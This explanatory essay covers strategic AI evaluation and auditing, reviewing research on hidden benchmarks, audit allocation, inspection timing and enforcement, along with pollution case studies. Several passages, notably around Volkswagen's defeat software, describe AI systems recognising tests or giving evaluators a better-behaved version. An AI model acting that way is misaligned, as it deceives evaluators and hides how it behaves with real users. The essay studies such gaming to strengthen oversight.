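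The benefit lasts much longer than the guarantee. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are spread evenly over the four languages, and the developer sees ten tasks a week, half in English and half in Spanish. The average score for users falls from 50 to 48.5 after 33 rounds, to 44.7 after 100 and to 37.0 after 1,000. If the evaluator drew tasks equally often from all four languages, the developer's learning wouldn't matter, because what it learned would match what users need.

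These figures depend on how firmly the developer holds its initial belief. The theorem's statement gives that belief the weight of one observation, while its proof gives it the weight of |F| observations, here 1,000. With a weight of one, users' average score would fall to 37.0 after one round of ten tasks. A developer with a research team would probably notice the absence of Hindi within a few weeks, so the slower decline under a weight of 1,000 looks optimistic.

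### Adding the missing tasks

The evaluator can respond by learning too. Truong and colleagues let her change the probabilities of her draws before each round. She finds a gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and shifts a share ρ of her draws to tasks in and around it. In the language example, users complain about the assistants' Hindi, and she starts to include tasks in Hindi. The manuscript also mentions finding gaps by reviewing coverage and by checking whether the ranking changes with the choice of tasks.

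If she shifts 10% of her draws each round, the limit on her original bias halves in about seven rounds. At 1% it takes 69. Some bias remains in either case, because each correction covers only one area. The corrections also make the developer's older observations obsolete. In the long run, the distance between its belief and social relevance stays below

k/(ρ|F| + k).

With 1,000 tasks and ten draws per round, that is 9% if ρ is 10%, but 50% if ρ is 1%. For real evaluators, ρ may be closer to 1%. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds each year.

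Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round:

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

For the case above, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and ρ at 10%, the formula recommends two tasks per round. The typical error would then be 0.14, which few users of a leaderboard would accept. It recommends so few tasks because it adds the variance of the score to the limit on the loss as if the two were in the same units. On this scale, an error of 0.2 is a variance of only 0.04, so noise has little effect on the recommendation. An evaluator who cares about an accurate ranking should give the variance more weight.

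### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

No developer has taken part in a test of this method. Truong and colleagues simulate a developer using data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic questions. They fit a statistical model to 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on each of eight underlying skills. The simulated developer must divide a fixed capacity among those skills. The evaluator knows only 90 of the 400 tasks in the full set, the ones that depend on four of the skills.

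When the evaluator publishes her tasks, publishing more of them doesn't help, because they all measure the same four skills. When she hides them, the system's average score over all 400 tasks rises from roughly 0.3 to roughly 0.5 as the developer learns about more skills and samples more tasks of its own. If the developer knows all eight skills but has few tasks to practise on, the score stays well below 0.5. The simulation assumes the developer believes that anything it knows about may be tested, so it can't show whether real developers think this way.

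In a longer simulation of 200 rounds, the evaluator draws between 1 and 64 tasks per round and corrects between 0% and 20% of her draws. The loss rises and then falls if she makes corrections, but otherwise it keeps growing, and faster when she draws more tasks. The total loss ranges from less than 0.1 to about 8 and is highest when she reveals many tasks and corrects slowly. According to Truong and colleagues, many benchmarks do this by default.

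The size of these losses is hard to judge because the plots are inconsistent. One shows a loss of at most about 0.006 per round, which would add up to 1.2 over 200 rounds, not 8. The formula for the best number of tasks also doesn't match the simulation especially well. It recommends about 10 tasks when ρ is 1% and about 12 when ρ is 10%, but the simulated losses are lowest at 3 and 34 tasks. When ρ is 10%, though, a wide range of choices does almost equally well, according to the manuscript.

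### Opaque pay schemes

The idea of hiding what a test rewards is much older than AI. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. In 2004, two researchers recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals, which were exploiting a published list of performance indicators. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

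In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to do some of each of two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which type he is. If the employer pays the same known rate for each task, he does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that as long as pay is a known linear function of performance, even offering a choice of contracts won't get both types of worker to work on both tasks.

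Suppose instead that a coin toss, whose result the worker can't foresee, decides which task she will pay for. If he neglects a task and the coin selects it, he earns little. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore spread his effort. In this simple version of the scheme, the gap between his efforts on the two tasks is

ln λ / (rβ),

where the harder task costs λ times as much effort, β is the rate of pay and r measures his dislike of risk. With λ = 1.2, β = 2.2 and r = 1, he puts 0.50 into the easier task and 0.42 into the other. With r = 0.1, the split is 0.91 to 0.08. Below about r = 0.08, he ignores the harder task altogether, and the coin toss achieves nothing.

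An opaque scheme costs the employer more, since the worker wants compensation for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task he finds easier, if he isn't risk-averse enough, or if she doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. An opaque scheme is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and she can measure his performance accurately. The benefit of opacity doesn't depend much on her ability to commit, since schemes in which she decides later work very similarly.

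A large AI company can probably absorb an unlucky score more easily than an employee can absorb a lost bonus. A small company whose next funding round depends on a single leaderboard may not be able to. Truong and colleagues model a developer that is indifferent to risk. In the language example, it still spreads its effort, because additional training in any one language helps less and less. If every hour of training helped equally, the developer would train only for the language it considered most likely to come up.

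Social value, as Truong and colleagues define it, is an average, so it would not reflect the difference. With constant returns, an assistant that scores 100 in one language and 0 in the other three has the same average as one that scores 25 in all four. The employer in the older model wants balance for its own sake. This is closer to what a safety evaluator needs, because an assistant that gives excellent advice on nine subjects and dangerous advice on the tenth may still have a very good average.

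### Secret tests and public trust

Hiding the tasks also makes it harder for anyone else to check the evaluator's work. In the companion preprint *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that an organisation which sells access to its benchmark or advises developers could shape the test to favour its clients. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if they could see neither the questions nor the reasons for choosing them.

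Secrecy may not last, either. A session at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, promoted benchmarks that their owners never release and keep updating, on the grounds that developers can't train on a test they have never seen. But the evaluator often has to send her questions to the developer's computers to get the answers. The companion preprint notes that people who take the SAT, an American college admission test, remember only a little of what they read, whereas an AI company can record every word. The evaluator can avoid this by running a copy of the system on her own machines, if the developer will give her one.

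The preprint recommends keeping the questions secret but publishing the design, meaning what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. It describes the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a partial precedent. The institute hides its test images, often even after an evaluation is over, and publishes its protocols and detailed results. Secrecy protects against systems that have memorised the answers, and publishing the design lets outsiders question the choice of tasks.

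However, it conflicts with the argument in *Strategic Evaluation*. If the published design lists only English and Spanish, the developer knows it can ignore Hindi. The evaluator could publish a broader design than she can currently test and fill it in over time. This would be honest if she said that some parts weren't ready, and the developer still wouldn't know which ones were.

Other proposals leave the tasks public. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) describes a way to publish a benchmark with a cap on scores, so that a score above the cap is a strong sign of leaked answers or gaming. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses *tune-before-test*, a procedure in which every system receives training for the benchmark before the evaluator scores it. Developers then gain little from doing that training themselves, and in the only equilibrium the ranking follows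 the systems' underlying quality. However, this is only quality on the benchmark's own tasks, so a developer still has no reason to train for Hindi if the benchmark contains none.

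## An auditor with limited capacity and a developer who watches where it looks

A system can do several kinds of harm, and an auditor may not have the staff to investigate them all. Suppose an AI system for screening job applications wrongly rejects some qualified people because of their age and others because of a disability. If the developer knows that the auditor will look mainly at age, it has more reason to fix the age problem than the disability problem.

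*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies an auditor (the evaluator above) who has this problem and sees only noisy statistics about each harm. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's record alters the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. The auditor divides a fixed total of ε, her *privacy budget*, among the statistics. Burnat and Davidson present this as a design for future audits, since they know of no AI audit that works this way. Their nearest precedent is the 2020 US census, which divided a fixed privacy budget among its statistics.

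### Dividing attention between two harms

The auditor moves first. For each harm j, she commits to a share πⱼ of her follow-up capacity and an amount εⱼ of the privacy budget. A function αⱼ(εⱼ), which runs from 0 to 1, measures how informative the statistic is at that level of noise. The product

ηⱼ = πⱼ × αⱼ(εⱼ)

is a score for how well she observes the harm. It isn't the probability of catching the developer, although it plays a similar role.

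The developer sees all this and chooses an effort mⱼ for reducing each harm. If gⱼ is the harm that remains, the developer minimises

Σ ηⱼ gⱼ + the cost of its efforts,

so it cares about a harm only as far as the auditor observes it. The auditor wants to minimise the *welfare-weighted observability gap*,

Σ wⱼ (1 − ηⱼ) gⱼ,

where wⱼ is the importance of harm j to society. The gap is large when important harms remain and she observes them badly.

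In an invented example that uses the paper's functions, a hiring system wrongly rejects 100 older applicants and 100 disabled applicants a year, and both harms matter equally. Effort m leaves 100e^(−m) wrongful rejections in a group and costs 50m². The auditor has a privacy budget of 3, and α(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε). The developer's best choice is the effort at which m × e^m = η.

| Share of follow-up and privacy budget spent on age | Scores (age, disability) | Wrongful rejections left | Total left | Observability gap |
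|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39, 0.39 | 75, 75 | 150 | 91 |
| 80% | 0.73, 0.09 | 63, 92 | 155 | 101 |
| 100% | 0.95, 0 | 58, 100 | 158 | 103 |

An even split works best here because each additional unit of effort on one harm achieves less than the last. Burnat and Davidson prove a related result for two equal harms and a developer that uses all of a fixed effort budget. If the auditor observes one harm better than the other, and the worse-observed harm counts at least as much toward the gap after weighting, the gap is larger than under an even split of the developer's effort. With an effort budget of 4 and the 80% allocation above, an even split would leave 164 wrongful rejections, but the strategic developer leaves 171.

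With a smaller privacy budget, an even split can do worse than focusing on age alone, because half of the follow-up capacity goes to a statistic that is mostly noise. If the budget is 1, splitting everything evenly leaves 169 wrongful rejections and a gap of 136, while putting everything into age leaves 166 and a gap of 124.

At a budget of 1.8, spending everything on age gives the smaller gap (110.0 against 111.2) but leaves more wrongful rejections (160.4 against 158.2). A harm adds less to the gap when the auditor observes it well, even though the rejected applicants are no better off. A regulator who mainly wants to reduce harm should therefore check total wrongful rejections as well.

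### Weighting by importance

When the harms differ in importance, the auditor has a reason to favour the more important ones. Burnat and Davidson give an example with three harms that are equal except that the first matters three times as much as each of the others. On the scale used above, an even split gives a gap of 331. Giving the first harm 60% of the follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget reduces the gap to 274. The weighted total of remaining harm also falls, from 419 to 397, because the developer puts more effort into reducing the first harm and less into the other two.

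But in this example the auditor would do better still by ignoring the other two harms. The gap would fall to 209 and the weighted total to 373. If each harm affects a different group, two groups would have no protection. An auditor who has to protect everyone needs a minimum for each group, which the model doesn't include.

Burnat and Davidson show that allocating effort in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, but one statistic needs less of the privacy budget to become informative. The auditor can reduce the gap slightly by moving some of the budget to the other statistic. With a budget of 2, moving 0.15 lowers the gap by about half a percent.

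No simple formula gives the best allocation, but a proposed method called SPAD searches for it. SPAD starts with some allocation, computes the developer's response and makes small changes that reduce the gap. It can get stuck at an allocation that is only locally best, so it is run from several starting points.

In simulated audits with ten harms and a developer that responds perfectly, SPAD's gap is 5–14% smaller than with an even split of effort if the harms matter equally, and 20–44% smaller if they don't. When the harms differ in importance, SPAD's gap is also 13–20% smaller than when the auditor allocates effort in proportion to importance. These results hold at all but the smallest privacy budget, where all the methods do about equally well.

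No real developer took part, and using SPAD requires knowing what it costs the developer to reduce each harm. The model also assumes that a statistic is equally informative whether the remaining harm is large or small. In reality, a large harm is easier to detect despite the noise, which should discourage the developer from neglecting one harm completely. If the developer could add its own noise, the results would no longer apply.

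### Keeping the target secret

All these allocations require the auditor to commit to them. Suppose she announces that she will spend 80% of her effort on age. Once the developer has responded, 63 wrongful rejections remain for age and 92 for disability, so she would rather look at disability. A developer that foresees this won't believe the announcement.

The auditor would also find it hard to keep to the even split, because she would learn more by using all her capacity on one of the two harms. If the developer can't see her choice, she can toss a coin. Each harm then has a 50% chance of a score of 0.95, which a developer that cares only about averages treats as 0.475. That is more than the 0.39 it faces under the published even split, so the developer reduces wrongful rejections to 71 in each group. The total falls from 150 to 143 and the gap from 91 to 75.

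This is a Nash equilibrium, so the auditor doesn't need to commit to it. After the developer responds, the two harms are equally large, so the auditor is indifferent to which one the coin selects. Burnat and Davidson do not consider this case, because the developer in their model always sees the allocation. The auditor would have to hide both the noise levels and the follow-up plans until the developer had finished. The advantage over an even split also depends on assuming that follow-up capacity and informativeness multiply. In the hidden-task model, which has no such multiplication, drawing one task at random gave a risk-neutral developer the same incentives as testing them all.

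Secrecy adds nothing if one harm matters much more than the others. In the example with three harms, an auditor who uses all her capacity on the first still leaves about 58 units of it. Each unit counts three times, so the remaining harm has a weight of 173, compared with 100 for each of the others. She has no reason to look elsewhere, and the developer can predict that without an announcement. So the coin toss is most useful when the harms still matter about equally after the developer has responded.

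The timing of audits raises a similar question. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. It combines five ways of manipulating the reports with five audit policies. In one case, the auditor checks four rounds chosen at random, and the firm wants to overstate its figure by five percentage points.

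If the firm knows which rounds the auditor will check, it reports honestly in those and overstates the figure in the other eight, so she never catches it. If she keeps the rounds secret and the firm always overstates, she catches it in all 30 simulated runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guesses which rounds she will check and behaves honestly in those lasts slightly longer, 2.1 rounds.

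Keeping audit dates secret doesn't help against a firm that weakens its evidence by using fewer cases. The auditor allows for sampling error, and that allowance grows from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points if the firm bases its figure on 100 cases instead of 1,000. A figure that is off by five points then passes even if she checks every round. A rule requiring at least 500 cases would catch this at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest firm that had only 100 cases to report.

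Under another policy, the auditor schedules two audits and, after finding a suspicious error, checks every later round. Against a firm that always overstates, this halves the misreporting in unaudited rounds, compared with four audits at regular intervals. But if the firm knows the two scheduled dates, it reports accurately on those dates and never triggers the extra checks.

The benchmark contains no payoffs, so its results are neither equilibria nor best responses to a commitment. The firm faces no consequences when it is caught and continues to overstate. The benchmark can show which manipulations a given policy would miss, but not which ones a firm would choose.

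### How much capacity a threat needs

An auditor can keep individual targets secret and still announce how often she will audit. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out the best audit probabilities for an auditor who can commit to them. Their main application is a benefits agency whose applicants may claim to qualify for more than they do. The agency knows how much each claim pays and how much it can recover if the claim is false.

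If the agency wants to limit what a false claim earns to u, it must audit claims of type k with probability

(pay(k) − u) / pen(k),

where pay(k) is what the claim pays and pen(k) is the penalty. Suppose the penalty is always 4 and u is 1. Claims that pay 1 then need no audits, claims that pay 2 need a 25% chance of one, and claims that pay 3 need 50%. The agency audits some claims more because they are more tempting to fake, whether or not they do more harm. An AI regulator that divided its effort by harm alone could therefore leave a profitable violation unchecked.

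Das and colleagues cautiously assume that if several equilibria are possible, the agency gets the worst one. In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, the penalty is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the poorer-paid applicants do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so in the worst equilibrium they all lie. The agency then earns an average of 0.25 per applicant. At a rate slightly above 25%, everyone is honest and it earns almost 1.875. There is no best rate, because any rate above 25% could be slightly lower and still keep everyone honest. Das and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can get as close as the agency likes to the best possible result.

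They also ask whether the agency should adjust its audit rates after seeing how many people made each claim. If each audit costs money but there is no fixed limit on the number of audits, adjusting the rates doesn't help, provided that larger claims don't carry disproportionately large penalties.

With a fixed limit on audits, the number of claims matters more. Suppose the example has 1,000 applicants and the agency can audit 200. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the larger payment and the agency can audit 40% of them, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the larger payment, the agency can audit only 20% and lying pays, so both outcomes are equilibria.

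To rule out the bad equilibrium, the agency needs enough capacity to audit more than 250 people, a quarter of all applicants. It can then promise to use all of that capacity whenever too many people claim the larger payment. If applicants believe this, they claim honestly, and the agency audits only about 125 of the 500 larger claims. About half of its capacity goes unused, but cutting it would bring back the bad equilibrium. Similarly, a regulator that hires only enough staff for a year in which most AI developers comply may have too few to keep them compliant.

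### Announcing the amount of inspection

Announcing an inspection level also has benefits in a game-theoretic model of data deletion. European and Chinese law let people ask companies to delete their personal data, but an AI model trained on that data may still reflect it. *Machine unlearning* is a way to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. It makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

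Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, let the company choose how much influence to leave in the model, which they call ε, while an auditor chooses a number of tests, m. (This ε measures incomplete deletion, whereas in the previous model it measured privacy loss.) The auditor detects a violation with probability

1 − e^(−mε),

so she is more likely to catch a company that leaves more influence. If she does, the company pays a fine and has to delete the data properly. In the main version, neither side sees the other's choice, and the game has one Nash equilibrium.

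As more people ask for deletion, the company complies less thoroughly, because full compliance would hurt the model more. One might expect the auditor to run more tests, but she may run fewer. With a fine of p and a cost of c per test, her best number is

m = ln(pε/c) / ε,

which falls as ε increases beyond about 2.7 × c/p. Suppose the fine is 10, a test costs 0.2, the legal standard is ε = 0.1 and the company's loss in accuracy is 2/ε. In equilibrium, ε is 0.107 and the auditor runs 15.7 tests on average. If twice as many people ask for deletion, the loss becomes 8/ε. The equilibrium ε rises to 0.135, but she runs only 14.1 tests and her chance of detection still rises from 81% to 85%.

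So a fall in inspections doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor has become less effective. Lin and colleagues cite falling audit numbers in China as consistent with this, although they could have fallen for many other reasons. The result also depends on the auditor counting fines as income. In this version, the company never sees her choice, so she can't influence what it does and chooses the number of tests that brings in the most money after costs.

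If she can announce the number of tests in advance and stick to it, she can also use that number to deter the company. She can't do worse than in the Nash equilibrium, because she could always announce the equilibrium number and get the same response. Lin and colleagues prove that disclosure makes enforcement more cost-effective, and in their experiments the company benefits too. They report that disclosure raises the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an earlier method. This percentage is hard to interpret because her payoff is calculated after subtracting costs and the harm from poor deletion, so the baseline can be close to zero.

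This is compatible with the case for keeping inspection dates secret. The company in this model can only choose how thoroughly to delete, so knowing the number of tests doesn't help it avoid them. When a developer can move its misbehaviour to another date or another kind of harm, the auditor can publish the amount of inspection and keep the individual targets secret.

### When nobody knows whether the inspector can act

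An announced inspection rate deters nobody if the inspector lacks the means to carry it out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that has to learn about the inspector's capacity from experience. The inspector is permanently either constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector manages an audit in only a small share of periods. A functioning one can choose between low and high effort, and even at low effort it audits more often than a constrained one. The firm sees each audit, including those that find nothing, and getting caught ends its dealings with the inspector.

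Suppose a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one 80% of the time at high effort, and the firm at first considers them equally likely. It then expects an audit with a probability of 41%. After one period without an audit, it thinks that the inspector is constrained with a probability of

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%,

and the audit rate it expects falls to 15%. After a second quiet period, it falls to 5%. In Lukyanov's numerical example, an undetected violation earns the firm 1, getting caught costs it 4, and an audit finds a violation 90% of the time. Ignoring future business, violating pays whenever the expected audit rate is below 22%.

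Lukyanov proves that a long enough run without audits leads to what he calls a *capacity trap*, in which every firm that isn't committed to honesty violates even though a functioning inspector is trying as hard as possible. The inspector's effort can't deter them because they no longer expect it to succeed.

The result holds in every sequential equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in which the players also act sensibly after unexpected events), and it doesn't require the inspector to commit to anything. But the number of quiet periods that guarantees it can be very large. If the firm values the next period's income at 90% of today's, the proof needs 575 in a row. The proof has to cover equilibria in which a functioning inspector makes little effort at first, so that the firm learns slowly, and allow for later audits that change the firm's mind. If the firm knew that a functioning inspector always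 tries hard, two quiet periods would be enough for it to violate. These figures therefore don't show how quickly a real firm would stop fearing inspection.

An audit that finds nothing lowers the odds that the inspector is constrained. With the numbers above, it divides those odds by 40, while a quiet period multiplies them by only 4.9, so one such audit more than offsets two quiet periods. It also makes the firm look more honest, which can give the inspector less reason to make an effort.

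Lukyanov also compares inspection systems that start with the same average audit rate. Suppose the constrained inspector could audit 12% of the time instead of 2%, while the functioning inspector's maximum fell from 80% to 70%. The firm would still expect a rate of 41% at first, but after a quiet period it would expect 27%, which is above the 22% threshold, instead of 15%. So a regulator may deter more violations by guaranteeing a minimum number of audits than by raising the maximum it can carry out. Publishing audits that find nothing could also help by showing other developers that the regulator is able to act, though Lukyanov's model has only one firm.

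### Firms that redesign after getting caught

In Lukyanov's model, a detected violation ends the relationship. But an AI developer may be able to change the system slightly and carry on, so that the regulator has to find the new version. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond in this way. They find that when fines are limited, the firm may comply from the start, stop after the regulator first catches it, or keep redesigning its violation. Each of these outcomes is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' choices depend only on the current situation.

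An invented example shows why all three can occur. A violation earns the firm 10 a month until the regulator detects it, the fine is 20, and a redesign costs 15. If the chance of detection each month is θ, a violation lasts 1/θ months on average and earns 10/θ. The first violation is profitable if 10/θ is more than 20, that is, if θ is below 50%. A redesigned violation must earn more than 35 to cover both the fine and the redesign, so it is profitable only if θ is below about 29%.

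Now suppose the regulator buys an AI monitoring tool that raises θ from 10% to 25%. The regulator then has two and a half times as many cases, one every four months instead of every ten, but the harm doesn't fall because the firm redesigns each time it is caught. If the tool had raised θ to 30%, the firm would have stopped after the first case. Jin and colleagues find the same threshold effect in their model, where monitoring investment below the threshold can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

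Firms can use AI too. If AI cut the cost of a redesign from 15 to 5, the regulator in the example would need to detect 40% of violations each month to stop the redesigns.

Better detection helps less if people have to review every case the tool flags. Suppose the tool flags 40 real violations and 360 harmless systems a month, and the regulator's staff can review 100 cases. If they choose at random, they will find about ten of the violations. Halving the false alarms would raise that to about 18, even if the tool detected no more violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is short, the tool's precision matters as much as how much it detects.

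## Diesel cars, air monitors and factories: how measured polluters behaved

There is little data on how AI developers behave when they expect an inspection, because outsiders may see a system's test results but seldom see what it does the rest of the time. The evidence on pollution is better. Regulators have measured it for decades, and researchers have sometimes taken a second measurement that the polluter had not prepared for. The difference shows what polluters did when they could predict the test or influence the tester.

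### Cars that recognised the test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a set sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected such tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Kovařík and colleagues cite this example in their 2025 paper on AI testing.

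Running the laboratory test more often would not have exposed this. Like a coding assistant that can always tell a test from real use, the cars could detect the test, so a pass showed only that the engine could run cleanly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable emissions equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. American regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

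In Europe, the manufacturer supplied the cars for approval testing and paid the laboratory that tested them. It could also choose which country's authority to apply to, and an approval from one country was valid throughout the European Union.

The EU has since changed the emissions test and how cars are chosen for testing. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on the road, where traffic and weather vary and software has more trouble recognising the test. Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, requires national authorities to check cars that are already on the market. It also lets the European Commission run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. A manufacturer can still prepare a car for its first approval, but it doesn't know which of its cars an authority will later pick from the market.

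An AI evaluator could copy both changes by using tasks from real customers and by buying access under an ordinary customer's name. Buying access would be less reliable than buying a car, because many AI systems remain on the developer's own computers after the purchase. A developer that recognises the evaluator's account could give it a better-behaved version.

An AI system is also easier to change after approval. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them several months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay to make the change harder to detect. The developer of an online AI system can replace the whole system overnight. An evaluator with a copy of the approved version could compare its answers with those customers receive. But if the system acts partly by chance, its answers vary anyway, so she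 would need many comparisons to notice a small change.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

Volkswagen's software had to work out when a test was taking place, whereas American counties could look up the days on which their air would be tested. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether each county meets national limits on particulate matter, the small particles in smoke and dust. Many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, because staff must collect the filters and a laboratory must analyse them. The EPA publishes the sampling dates for the whole next year.

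*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite measures how much sunlight particles in the air block, which gives an estimate of how many there are. It passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. The sample covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Pollution was steady through the six-day cycle except on the monitored day, when it dropped. Unmonitored days were 1.6% dirtier on average, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather can't easily explain the gap, since weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle and the gap appears only where somebody had a reason to make monitored days cleaner.

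| Where and when | How much dirtier unmonitored days were |
|---|---|
| All sites with a one-day-in-six monitor | 1.6% |
| After a month with fine-particle levels above the annual limit | more than 7% |
| After a month with levels far below the limit | no detectable gap |
| Sites with a one-day-in-three monitor | less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sites with daily monitoring | no detectable gap |
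| Sites on the six-day calendar that measure pollutants without a legal limit | no detectable gap |

Zou also followed 490 sites where the monitor eventually shut down. The gap there was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared after the shutdown.

In Burnat and Davidson's simulated audits, a firm that knew the audit dates misreported in every round without an audit. The counties changed their behaviour much less. The average gap is small because most counties were in no danger of breaking the limit and had nothing to gain from a clean sample. For a county close to the limit, a 7% gap can determine whether it complies. If a county's fine-particle level were normally 16 micrograms per cubic metre, against an annual limit of 15, and it kept up that gap all year, its monitor would record just under 15, assuming ground readings changed in proportion to the satellite's.

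The improvement on monitored days seems to have been real, though brief. When a monitor shut down, pollution rose on the days it would have run and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to the days in between. So the schedule probably didn't make the other five days worse, but it did give the EPA figures that were too low. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because Zou could not detect a significant overall rise in pollution.

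It is less clear who was responsible for the gap. The EPA applies the limit to the county, not to individual factories, and a factory would rarely know how close the county was to exceeding it. Local governments do know, and they risk losing federal approval for highway projects if the county violates the limit. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In data on 346 cities and regions from 2004 to 2013, Zou found that a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to produce the whole gap, so most of it must come from cutbacks that nobody has observed directly.

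Some local governments seem to have interfered with the measurements too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for monitors that stopped working when pollution was expected to be high. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. A test of more than 1,300 monitors found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that records its own system's failures could also stop recording when failures are likely, so an evaluator should treat gaps in those records as a warning sign.

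Zou doubts that a random schedule would work well here, because staff need notice to collect the samples, and local governments that receive the dates in advance may pass them on to polluters. More frequent monitoring looks more promising, since the gap nearly disappears when sites sample every third day. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling, so six times as many samples cost only about twice as much. The costs of automated AI tests are probably similar, with most of the money going to designing the test and little to running it again.

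The size of the gap depends on how easily the polluter can adjust, so it is a poor guide to what an AI developer would do. Zou found large gaps in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can shift work between days. Shifting work would be expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock. Software that detects a test can change its behaviour at almost no cost, so evaluators may need to prepare for a gap closer to Volkswagen's fortyfold difference than to a county's 7%.

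### Auditors who depend on the factory

Even a surprise test is of little use if the tester has a reason to report a pass. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with this regulator, covering all 473 factories that had to submit audits in two industrial regions. About half kept the usual system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the pollution measurements for a random 20% of the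 audits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For particles from factory boilers, the auditors' reports and the engineers' readings looked like this:

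| Share of factories | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Usual system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Here "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found no cluster of readings in that range, although honest readings could have clustered there if factories had aimed carefully for the limit. The auditors had apparently made up their numbers, choosing values that would not attract attention.

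Prices are further evidence that many auditors weren't taking all the samples. Factories under the usual system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Unlike the saver, who wanted a thorough inspection but couldn't verify one, the factories that paid these auditors didn't want one.

Under the usual system, 29% of all air and water readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. This supports the prediction that an auditor will be lenient if the inspected party chooses and pays them, and suggests that the terms of the job matter more than the auditor's character.

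The experiment can't show which change was responsible, since every factory in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher pay alone, auditors could keep the extra money and carry on as before, and random checks would do little as long as a reputation for leniency brought in customers. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When this began in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings typically vary) relative to the usual system. But the researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed.

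The factories also responded to the reform, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than under the usual system. A few very dirty factories under the usual system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

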